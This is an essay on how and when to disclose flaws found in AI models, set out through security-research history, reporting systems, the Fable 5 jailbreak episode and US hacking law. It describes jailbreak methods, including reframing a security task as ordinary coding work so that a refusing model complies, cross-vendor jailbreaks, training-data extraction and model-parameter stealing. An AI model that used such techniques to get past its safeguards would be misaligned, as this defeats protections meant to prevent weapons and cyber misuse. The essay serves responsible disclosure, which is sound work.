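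Rescorla tried to estimate p, the chance that a flaw will be rediscovered, from a public database of vulnerabilities. If researchers were using up a limited supply of flaws, reports about a program should become rarer as it ages, and any given flaw would be fairly likely to be found again. Under assumptions that favored disclosure, the fastest decline he could fit to the data implied that half of a program's flaws would be found in about 2.5 years. The data were also consistent with no decline at all, in which case rediscovery would be so rare that reporting would mostly do harm.

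Two years later Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, objected that Rescorla's database did not reliably record when a flaw had entered a program. They went through the source code history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, and dated 140 flaws by hand. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the 7.5-year study period began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The supply seemed to be shrinking, but slowly, since half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be reported. They couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the fall may reflect waning interest.

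With a larger data set, they also corrected *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005), which had predicted a faster decline. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and found that both programs became more secure with age.

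Ozment and Schechter have the better evidence on whether finding flaws improves software. But the dispute matters less to someone deciding whether to wait 60 days, because both sides' figures imply that flaws are rediscovered slowly. If half of a program's flaws are found in 2.5 years, about 4.5% are found in the first 60 days, some of them by honest researchers.

The research institute RAND measured rediscovery more directly in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), using data on more than 200 exploits for flaws that vendors hadn't known about. It estimated that other people find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year, or roughly 1% in 60 days. In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris found that about 13% of the flaws in Google's Chrome browser were rediscovered within 60 days. The gap probably comes from the samples, since many researchers study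 Chrome and RAND's exploits came from a private group. RAND also couldn't count attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet.

In the example, waiting is better than publishing at once whichever of these figures is used. But the figures all predate the use of AI to find bugs. Rescorla called the rate of independent rediscovery an open question in a 2004 mailing-list exchange, and it is open again now that Anthropic is seeing more rediscovery.

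Rescorla's argument for silence is also weaker for a hosted model. It depends on the harm that occurs because people are slow to install patches. When the developer fixes a hosted model, every user gets the fix at once, so that harm is close to zero and a private report helps if there is any real chance that an attacker will find the flaw.

But if attackers are already using the flaw, waiting causes 60 units of harm, the same as publishing, so publishing is better if it helps even a few users protect themselves. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company's rules for bugs that its Claude models find in other people's software, accordingly sets a target of seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

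Someone who finds a jailbreak should often assume that attackers already have something equivalent. Many jailbreaks circulate on social media, and simple, public techniques can be enough to build a universal one, so keeping one more secret protects hardly anyone. But a jailbreak that defeats a developer's best protections against requests about biological weapons may have few substitutes, and secrecy then gives the developer useful time to fix it. The finder therefore needs to judge how much the jailbreak adds to the methods in circulation, even if nobody else has found the same wording. Nobody seems to have measured this for jailbreaks the way RAND did for software vulnerabilities.

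### What developers can fix

Large software companies can usually fix what outsiders report. Vendors fixed nearly all of the flaws that Project Zero reported under its 90-day rule before the details came out. Volunteer maintainers have more trouble, and AI has added to it. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities found by Claude models to 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 (12%). That share should rise, because patches take time, and some of the reports may be wrong, since 3,225 went out without an independent check. Still, a maintainer who has a hundred valid reports can't fix the flaws faster just because a deadline is approaching.

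Anthropic's deadlines for these reports fall from 90 days to 30 or 45 in January 2027. The company will share details sooner if a patch comes out, but it generally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days so that users can install the fix. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. The company says that it won't send a project large batches without first trying to agree on a pace, and that it includes a candidate patch when its tools produce one.

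Anthropic has not always met its disclosure deadlines. Within weeks of the launch of Anthropic's public list of findings, the security company VulnCheck counted ten that were past the old 90-day deadline and still undisclosed.

These deadlines generally don't apply to outsiders' reports of flaws in Claude, which fall under a separate policy. They apply when Claude finds a bug in someone else's program and Anthropic, as the finder, sets a deadline to push the vendor to fix it. Anthropic is the vendor when an outsider finds a flaw in Claude. The repairs also differ, because many of the bugs Claude finds are memory errors in particular lines of code, for which Claude can sometimes draft the patch, while a harmful tendency in Claude can't be traced to a line of code.

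One version of Anthropic's bug bounty terms asks researchers to keep even the existence of a vulnerability private until the company confirms in writing that they may disclose it. Read literally, the terms let Anthropic decide when the wait ends, a power it doesn't give maintainers when it reports vulnerabilities to them.

In an early test of software-style notice for a chatbot, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI on August 30, 2023, that a simple prompt made ChatGPT recite text from its training data, including people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 memorized passages for about $200. They gave OpenAI 90 days before they published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). OpenAI could block the prompt, but the model still held the text, and the researchers distinguished between patching an exploit and fixing the vulnerability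 behind it.

Notice worked better for a different attack a few months later. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's interface for programmers to work out the parameters of one layer of two older models for under $20. They warned the vulnerable companies before publishing in March, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The attack relied on numerical details that the interfaces returned along with the text, so the companies could restrict those details without retraining their models. This change was close to an ordinary software fix, which is probably why the software norm suited this attack.

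If no fix is coming, a deadline mostly postpones the harm. Suppose the earlier example has no fix, and the harm is counted over a year. Attackers still have a 10% chance of finding the flaw in each 60-day period. One option is to warn the public without giving the method. Rain forest puppy thought such announcements send other people looking for the flaw, so assume a warning triples the chance to 30%.

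| What the finder publishes | Expected harm in a year |
|---|---|
| The full method, at once | 365 |
| The full method, after 60 days | 308 |
| A warning without the method | 216 |
| Nothing | 96 |

Publishing the method is the worst choice here, and waiting 60 days first barely helps. Publishing could still be right if other researchers need the details to develop a defense. Silence comes out best only because the table doesn't count the harm users could avoid if they were warned. If a warning let them avoid more than about 56% of the harm, it would be better than silence.

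### Whether deadlines make developers act

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested whether making a flaw public speeds up its repair. They used records from CERT/CC, which gives vendors a protected period, and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. On any given day, a vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For example, if publication raised a constant daily chance of 1% to 2.5%, the average wait would fall from 100 days to about 40. Vendors patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others. Publication dates weren't random, though, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws that become public early.

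Immediate publication is a bad idea even if it speeds up repairs. If it cut the repair time in the example from 60 days to 24, attackers would do 24 units of harm, eight times as much as with a quiet 60-day wait. A deadline is attractive because the vendor may hurry to avoid publication while attackers still don't know about the behavior.

How long should the deadline be? Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, treated this as a game between a vendor and a coordinator acting for the public. In simplified notation, the coordinator first chooses T, the publication date, and the vendor then chooses t, the date of its patch. A quicker patch costs more to develop, and C(t) is that cost. Users' losses, L(t, T), grow when the patch is late and when publication comes before it. Society as a whole would want the smallest total of C(t) + L(t, T), but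 the vendor minimizes

C(t) + λ L(t, T)

where λ is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears, for example through lost customers. Because λ is usually below 1, the vendor tends to patch later than would be best for everyone, and the coordinator can push it to hurry by choosing an earlier T. In extensions of the model, Arora and colleagues found that a longer protected period didn't always produce a better patch. They also found that the coordinator should publish sooner if some users can protect themselves with a workaround.

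This reasoning applies fairly well to a dangerous jailbreak on a hosted model. Publication would let more people misuse the model, and the developer would get some of the blame, so the developer has a reason to fix the jailbreak before the deadline. Most victims of a resulting weapon or fraud would not be the developer's customers, which probably makes λ small. In the disclosure model, a small λ supports a shorter deadline.

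This reasoning doesn't hold for a chatbot that encourages delusions. The threat in the 2008 model is that publication adds to users' losses until the patch arrives. If nobody is exploiting the flaw, publication reduces those losses because some users will be more careful, and the developer has only embarrassment and lost business to fear. In 2004 Rescorla knew of no good data showing that embarrassment pushed vendors to write more secure software. Embarrassment may work better on companies that sell chatbots to the general public, because their customers understand a story about a delusional user more easily than one about a buffer overrun. But if publicity is what makes the developer act, a long private wait delays the repair.

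### What users gain from an early warning

Most people can do little about a software flaw before a patch exists. Some administrators can switch off the affected feature or block certain traffic, which was part of Rauch's 1999 case for openness. In the original example, however, publishing immediately would be better than waiting only if users could avoid more than 95% of the harm from publication. That is implausible for most features, though plausible for one that hardly anyone needs.

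Users of a chatbot have more options. Without any technical knowledge, they can stop asking it for emotional support, switch to another product, or keep a child away from it. In a version of the example with no attacker, a chatbot encourages delusions, which does 1 unit of harm a day to users who don't know about the problem, and the developer needs 60 days to retrain it. Secrecy doesn't reduce this harm, so waiting for the retraining results in 60 units of harm. If a warning would help users and their families avoid a third of the harm, publishing immediately results in 40.

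A short notice period can still be worthwhile, because the developer may start on a repair or spot an error in the finding. Publishing a false alarm could drive people away from a product that was helping them. In this example, waiting five days would result in a loss of less than 2 units.

The one-third figure is a guess. People who are deep in a delusion may be the least likely to believe a warning about the chatbot that reinforces it. But even a small benefit to users justifies publishing when the news doesn't help attackers. Sometimes it could help them. For example, if a model sexually grooms minors, full transcripts might show abusers how to elicit the behavior, so the researcher should describe the flaw and withhold the transcripts.

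Reporting channels don't always allow the reporter to publish. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that nine allowed public disclosure. OpenAI's security program did, but its form for reporting harmful content did not, even though early publication is often easiest to justify for harmful content.

### How Transluce decides on notice

When Transluce finds a security vulnerability in a publicly available system, its policy is generally to publish within 60 days of notifying the developer. It waits longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers if the flaw seems transferable to their systems.

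For behavioral flaws, Transluce doesn't promise advance notice or set a fixed notice period. It considers whether a specific, feasible fix exists or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem. It also considers whether the developer is likely to make the fix during a reasonable notice period, and whether keeping the flaw private in the meantime would help or harm the public. For example, publicity might help consumers choose safer products without meaningfully helping attackers.

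Transluce would have little reason to delay publishing a finding that a model flatters its users. Retraining may reduce the flattery without curing it, attackers gain nothing from the news, and consumers can choose another product. But a short delay is sensible if a chatbot gives teenagers advice on hiding an eating disorder whenever they phrase the question in a certain way, even though this flaw is also behavioral. The developer could probably block that phrasing within days, and publishing it would show other teenagers how to get the advice.

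Because Transluce sets notice periods case by case, developers can't plan around them, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it treats all developers alike. Transluce may also skip notice for developers that retaliate against researchers. When it tests a model under a nondisclosure agreement, it promises only to try to follow the spirit of the policy within the agreement's limits. It could address most of these concerns by stating in each publication how much notice it gave the developer and why.

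### Open weights, partial fixes and permanent withholding

The developer of an open-weight model can correct the next version but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Rescorla's objection is strongest here, because publication exposes copies that may never get a fix. A company that has built a service on the model can still add its own filter or move to the corrected version, but only if it learns about the flaw.

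Keeping an ordinary jailbreak of an open-weight model secret achieves little, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Secrecy matters more if the same jailbreak also works on hosted models, or if attackers could use the flaw against someone else's service, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read.

Even for hosted models, a fix may be incomplete when the deadline arrives. For example, the developer's new filter might catch the reported jailbreak but miss reworded versions. Publishing the exact prompts would then help attackers find variants that work, but a finder who waits for a complete fix may never publish. A reasonable compromise is to retest shortly before the deadline and publish the finding on time, leaving out the exact wording if variants still work.

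The finder also has a reason to withhold some prompts from the developer. A developer that receives every prompt can train the model to refuse only those, leaving the finder no independent way to check whether the wider problem is fixed. Transluce therefore reserves the right to withhold some of its attack prompts, but gives developers enough representative examples to reproduce the flaw.

Some details should never become public. Transluce makes an exception to publication for information hazards, meaning information whose release would foreseeably do more harm than good. The exception covers child sexual abuse material and specific details that would help someone produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Transluce may still give the developer more specific information than it gives the public.

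The dangerous output and the prompt that produced it need different treatment. Working instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the developer repairs the model, so no notice period makes them safe to publish. A prompt that works only on one hosted model becomes mostly harmless once the developer properly fixes the flaw or retires the model, and the finder can then release it for other researchers to study. If the prompt also works on downloaded copies of the model or on other companies' models, the finder has to withhold it much longer, perhaps permanently.

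A researcher who withholds the details of a flaw can still name the model and version, describe the type of harm, give the number of tests and failures, and say when the developer received the report and what it did in response. Users need this information to decide whether to trust the product, but they don't need the prompt itself.

Withholding a transcript prevents readers from checking the finding and makes it easier for a developer to dismiss. A researcher could partly address this by publishing a hash of the transcript, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered it. Anthropic's list of bugs found by Claude includes a hash of the details of each finding it has reported or plans to report. The hash wouldn't prove that the researcher's finding was correct, but an auditor who later received the transcript could use it to confirm that the transcript hadn't changed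 since the hash was published.

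## Whom to tell: developers, coordinators, governments or the public

Coordinated disclosure starts with the vendor because the vendor can repair the product. Davidson's choice was easy when he found the React flaw because Meta was responsible for the code. Someone who finds harmful behavior in an AI model may have to choose among several parties, since rival companies' models may share the flaw or the product may run on a model that a different company trained. Some harms also concern a regulator or a child-protection body, which can't repair the model but has powers the developer lacks.

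### Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that attacks developed on open-weight models also got past the safeguards of several companies' commercial chatbots. The DNS flaw also affected many vendors, but their products all followed the same faulty protocol. The chatbot companies had trained their models separately, so they had no shared protocol or component to correct.

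Jailbreaks still transferred between companies' chatbots two years later. The CERT Coordination Center's (CERT/CC) *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two that worked across chatbots with almost the same wording. The first worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the second worked on seven of those. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak minor on its own but thought their wide reach increased the risk.

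CERT/CC notified five developers on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18, and X, which it listed as the company behind Grok, on April 8. It published on April 25, giving the first five developers 50 days' notice and X 17. It gave no notification date for Microsoft, although Copilot was among the affected services. Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models at the time, so CERT/CC may have thought that telling OpenAI was enough.

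CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but its entries for seven companies include a statement from only one, DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in its architecture. CERT/CC then marked DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak, although the same notice lists it among the services on which that jailbreak worked. The notice doesn't make clear which companies fixed what. A coordinator can clearly reach rival AI developers, but this case is weak evidence that it can get them to act together.

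Katie Moussouris, a security executive who designed Microsoft's first program for flaws that affect several vendors, traces multi-vendor disclosure to Kaminsky's DNS flaw. Almost all the DNS vendors released their patches together, but with a jailbreak each developer has to work out its own remedy, and they will finish at different times. If each of eight developers independently has an 80% chance of fixing a jailbreak within 60 days, the chance that all eight finish in time is 0.8^8, or about 17%. Publishing everything on day 60 will therefore usually expose at least one company's users, while waiting for every fix lets the slowest developer set the publication date. The finder can avoid most of this problem by publishing on day 60 but leaving out the jailbreak's exact wording.

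None of this shows how often jailbreaks transfer between models, and one that works on one model may fail on the next. But Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2026 that AI researchers had asked them several times where to report flaws that involved more than one developer. Often the answer was several places, each with its own form. They found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when a competitor's model plausibly has the same weakness. If the finder tells only one company, the others may not learn of the flaw until attackers do.

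### Products that run on another company's model

Suppose a tutoring app encourages a pupil to harm himself. The app's maker wrote the instructions the model receives before each conversation and may have added a filter. A different company trained the model. The pupil's parents see only the app, so they can't tell which company's work caused the reply.

A researcher who finds a harmful behavior in an app built on another company's model can try the same conversation on the model developer's own service. If the behavior appears there too, both companies need the report, because the developer can correct the model for every app that uses it, while the app's maker can add a filter sooner. If the behavior appears only in the app, the researcher should tell the app's maker first. The test isn't conclusive, since the app may use an older version of the model or different settings.

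Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box, so a developer may not learn that the flaw appeared in another company's product, such as the coding tool Cursor. Companies that build on a model may also be slow to adopt the developer's fix, as with ordinary software. If they have trained the model further, the fix may not carry over to their version. Longpre and colleagues left flaws that spread in this way to future work.

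### Harms that concern other bodies

If a model generates sexual images of children, the developer should be told, but sending the evidence may be a crime. Child-safety experts consulted by Longpre and colleagues recommended splitting the report. The reporter would send the prompts and images to a specialized body, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, following that body's instructions. A second report would identify the model and the type of risk but omit the prompts and images. Some experts wanted to remove free-text boxes from the second report because even a detailed description might count as distribution.

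A regulator is useful when the developer doesn't think anything is wrong. The developer of a hiring model that marks women down may regard the scores as accurate predictions and close the report. A regulator that enforces discrimination law can investigate without the developer's agreement. The European Union's AI Act introduces mandatory incident reports for high-risk systems, but an outsider's complaint to a developer doesn't automatically become one.

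### Twelve places to send a report

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. Developers run four of them. Most of the others are public databases of AI failures or are run by security coordinators, such as CERT/CC and the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Mozilla's 0DIN pays for reports of AI flaws and coordinates with the affected companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a framework that some governments use internally, but it has no public form yet.

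| System | Covers | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports | Fields in form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, vulnerability form | Own systems | Yes | Yes | 9–20 |
| Google, AI vulnerability program | Own systems | No | Yes | 10–12 |
| OpenAI, harmful content form | Own systems | No | No | 12–15 |
| OpenAI, security form | Own systems | No | Yes | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Any | Yes | Yes | 23–29 |
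| CISA | Any | No | Yes | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | No | Yes | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | No | No | 13–19 |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Any | No | Yes | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Yes | No | 19 |
| AIAAIC Repository | Any | No | No | 10 |
| OECD framework | Any | No | Yes | 29 |

Eight of the 12 reporting systems have some process for passing reports to other organizations. That figure is less encouraging than it looks, because three of the eight are developers' forms, and a company can have such a process without ever warning a rival. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, so anyone who fears losing access to a product has fewer options.

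A longer reporting form doesn't always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields and covered 11 of the kinds the researchers looked for, while the AI Incident Database's form had 19 fields and covered 9. Coordinators said that to set priorities, they need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only CERT/CC and Google asked about this. Only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material.

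Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, mostly in North America and Europe. Nine worked for AI developers and 14 were academics, and the rest came from coordinators, incident databases, bug bounty companies and other groups. From the comparison and these conversations the researchers identified five problems:

- Reporters don't know that channels exist or what happens to a report afterward.
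- Systems accept different kinds of flaws and sort them into categories that don't match.
- Forms leave out details that recipients need for triage.
- Recipients rarely share what they receive, so reporters fill in several forms.
- Reporters get little guidance on material that is illegal to possess.

The third problem is hard to solve because security researchers warned that long forms would discourage reports, but developers asked for the model version, the country and a way to find the conversation in their logs. Researchers also expected near-identical reports to flood any popular channel, since many people can submit slight variations of the same prompt.

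### How FLARE-AI classifies and routes a report

Longpre and colleagues designed the FLARE-AI form to deal with these problems. Its opening questions screen out child sexual abuse material and sort the report into one of the four types, from hazard to security incident. The form then shows only the questions that suit that type. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

When the reporter selects a product, the form shows the developer's relevant policies to help identify the rule that the behavior violates. It then produces a machine-readable file, with answers in standard categories that software can convert to the formats of CERT/CC and other recipients. The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone, and the system doesn't store a copy by default. Otherwise, the form suggests sending it to the developer of each model the reporter named, to a coordinator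 if the problem is a security vulnerability, and to an incident database if harm has occurred. Developers can receive the full technical details, while public databases receive less. Several organizations have committed to accepting these reports.

This means reporters don't have to fill in a separate form for each company, but the suggestions still depend on what the reporter knows. The researchers' sample report describes the 2024 attack that recovered part of a model's parameters. It names only OpenAI's systems and lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as recipients, although Google also changed its interface because of the attack. A reporter who had tested only OpenAI's models would need to suspect that other companies were vulnerable, or rely on a coordinator to find out.

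Sending a report to more parties also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the details early, the chance of a leak with twenty recipients is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Leaking a report that a chatbot flatters its users does no damage, so the reporter may as well tell everyone. A jailbreak for weapons information should go only to the developers whose models it affects and perhaps one coordinator.

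Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before, and Longpre and colleagues fixed the parts where testers got stuck. Nobody has tested whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. It could plausibly increase reporting by showing people channels they didn't know about, but developers that ignore reports sent to them directly can also ignore those sent through FLARE-AI.

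### Incident databases and the Shared AI Findings Exchange

The AI Incident Database collects cases of harm that have appeared in the news, across all companies. It suits a researcher who wants a public record of a case or wants to show that the case belongs to a pattern. The database had no process for passing reports to developers when Longpre and colleagues examined it, so it isn't a way to get a flaw fixed. It also leaves out near misses and anything a company has kept quiet, because it relies on published cases.

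On August 4, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies wrote the plan. The alliance was a week old and had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

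The exchange would take confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify the organizations at risk, look for safeguards that keep failing in the same way, and publish advice and reusable tests. It is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary, confidential reports of safety problems from people in aviation. The exchange would be governed independently so that no company controls the findings.

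Aviation is a good model for getting organizations to admit their own mistakes, which competing AI companies have little reason to do in public. SAFE's usefulness to an outsider who finds a flaw in someone else's model is less clear. A jailbreak found in a test may not count as an incident or a near miss, and confidential handling could leave users uninformed. The Linux Foundation didn't name OpenAI, Anthropic or Google among the drafters, and an exchange without them would receive little information about the most widely used models. The August document was a draft for public comment, and the foundation gave no date for opening the exchange.

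### The Fable 5 case

Governments, unlike coordinators, can force a product off the market. In June 2026 a report about a jailbreak reached the US government, and Anthropic withdrew two models within about a day.

Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 was very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so only a small group of trusted organizations received it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was the same underlying model with strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that Amazon researchers wrote the report on bypassing those safeguards. Amazon was an unusual outsider because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies with access to the Mythos models.

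The researchers gave Fable 5 programs that contained known or planted vulnerabilities. It refused a direct request to examine the programs' security but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary programming work. It then identified some of the vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that demonstrated an attack.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), who spoke to more than half a dozen people involved, reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. The date is uncertain. Kahn (2026), writing three days earlier in *‘Fix this code’*, said it was unclear when Amazon first made contact. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's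 Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon shared the research report with officials that night, and that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Meanwhile, Anthropic gave the report to Moussouris and asked for her opinion.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order required a license before any foreign person could access either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

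### What the parties dispute

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source close to the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12, cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) includes both Sacks's account and a report that Amodei had argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow. Both could be partly true, since an official could easily have heard that argument as a refusal.

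They also disagree about how serious the finding was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the demonstration attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

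Moussouris agreed with Anthropic after reading the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order misguided and said the researchers had made requests that defenders make every day. She argued that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing software. She read the report at Anthropic's request but said the company wasn't paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The signatures therefore show how much defenders valued these models but are weak evidence about what Amazon found.

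The government's best argument is that a small vulnerability matters more in a model as capable as Mythos, because someone might expand it. An official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they were less capable, and another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". According to a press report, officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which would have justified haste. Nolan noted that the evidence was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised Chinese access with the company. Just Security pointed out that the government hadn't published the order or its reasons, so outsiders can't check this argument.

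Even the role of Amazon's report is in dispute. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, and said other departments had not needed to review the order. It is also unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test Fable 5.

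As a fix, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. Moussouris therefore underestimated how well a filter could block this technique, but she was right that it would hinder defenders. In July she complained that overly sensitive safeguards were still getting in defenders' way.

### When to tell a government

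A finder who tells CERT/CC knows roughly what will happen, because CERT/CC publishes its deadlines. Amazon's report went to officials who had no public standard for judging a jailbreak and no set period for the developer to respond. Herrera and Nolan couldn't establish whether Jassy expected the order. A government that receives a jailbreak report may do nothing or may cut off every legitimate user, and the finder will have little influence over which it does.

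Reporting to the government got results quickly. Within three weeks Anthropic had a new filter, had promised round-the-clock monitoring of its main channels for jailbreak reports, and was launching a program for researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. But the government could probably have got the filter without the shutdown, for example by giving Anthropic written evidence and a deadline of a week or two. The shutdown may also make AI companies less open with the government, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article.

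Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it hopes will let developers and governments discuss risks in the same terms. The proposed scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it requires of an attacker, and how easily others can obtain it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. It might score higher on the others because the requests were simple, though turning the answers into working scripts took several manual steps. Developers have an interest in low scores, so the scale would be more credible if an independent body applied it.

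A report to Anthropic may now also reach the government, because the company promised as part of the settlement to notify the government when it learns of significant jailbreaks. A researcher who wants to limit who sees a finding should ask about this before sending the details.

Governments can't usefully help with most flaws. A government is worth involving when a flaw could seriously hurt people who don't use the product and the developer can't or won't act, or when attackers are already exploiting the flaw on a large scale. Even then, the finder should give the developer and the government the same written report, so that any disagreement between them is about the same evidence. The report should include results from running the same test on other public models, because much of the Fable 5 dispute was about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't already get elsewhere.

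## What the law forbids and excuses

A thorough report of a behavioral flaw also records anything the tester did that broke the law or the developer's rules. How much trouble that record could cause depends mostly on authorization and good faith. Authorization is permission to use a computer, given by whoever controls it. Good faith means testing to find and fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. In the United States, authorization largely determines whether a test is a computer crime, while good faith mostly affects whether a prosecutor will bring charges.

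Suppose a researcher opens an ordinary account with a chatbot company, sends 5,000 prompts to measure how often the chatbot gives advice on self-harm, and publishes the transcripts. She paid for the account and didn't break into anything. But she probably used a script, because typing them at one a minute would take about 83 hours.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main law US prosecutors use against computer crime. It prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The Act doesn't define authorization, and courts disagreed for years about whether someone with a valid login could commit the crime by breaking the owner's rules for using the computer. Under that broader reading, any company could make an activity a federal crime by banning it in its terms of service.

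The closest case to chatbot testing is *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). A group of academics planned to create fake profiles on hiring websites to test whether the sites discriminated against some applicants. The sites' terms prohibited fake profiles, so the academics sued the government to establish that they could not be prosecuted. A federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not, by itself, a crime under the CFAA, then dismissed the case because the academics no longer risked prosecution. Like the self-harm researcher, they planned to use ordinary accounts to look for harmful behavior that involved no attacker. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, because it came from a trial court.

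In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded authorized access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his motive for using it didn't matter under the Act.

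The self-harm researcher is in a better position than Van Buren, because the company invites the public to use its chatbot and her motive is respectable. Her remaining risk is that the justices expressly left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can make access unauthorized. A company could argue that its terms deny access to anyone who plans to test its safeguards. That argument seems weak after *Van Buren*, since a rule about what a customer may ask is much closer to a rule about purpose than to a locked file.

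Jailbreaks are harder to classify. If a model refuses a request but answers a reworded prompt, the company might call the refusal a technical gate. But the model generated the answer in reply to text typed into the same box every customer uses, rather than retrieving it from a restricted file. A tester who makes a chatbot reveal another customer's files faces much greater legal risk, because those files are off limits to her however she words the prompt.

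A company can also revoke authorization. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms was not enough for liability under the CFAA, but that the defendant's access was unauthorized after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. If the chatbot company bans the self-harm researcher and tells her in writing to stay away, opening a second account would be legally riskier than sending all of her first 5,000 prompts.

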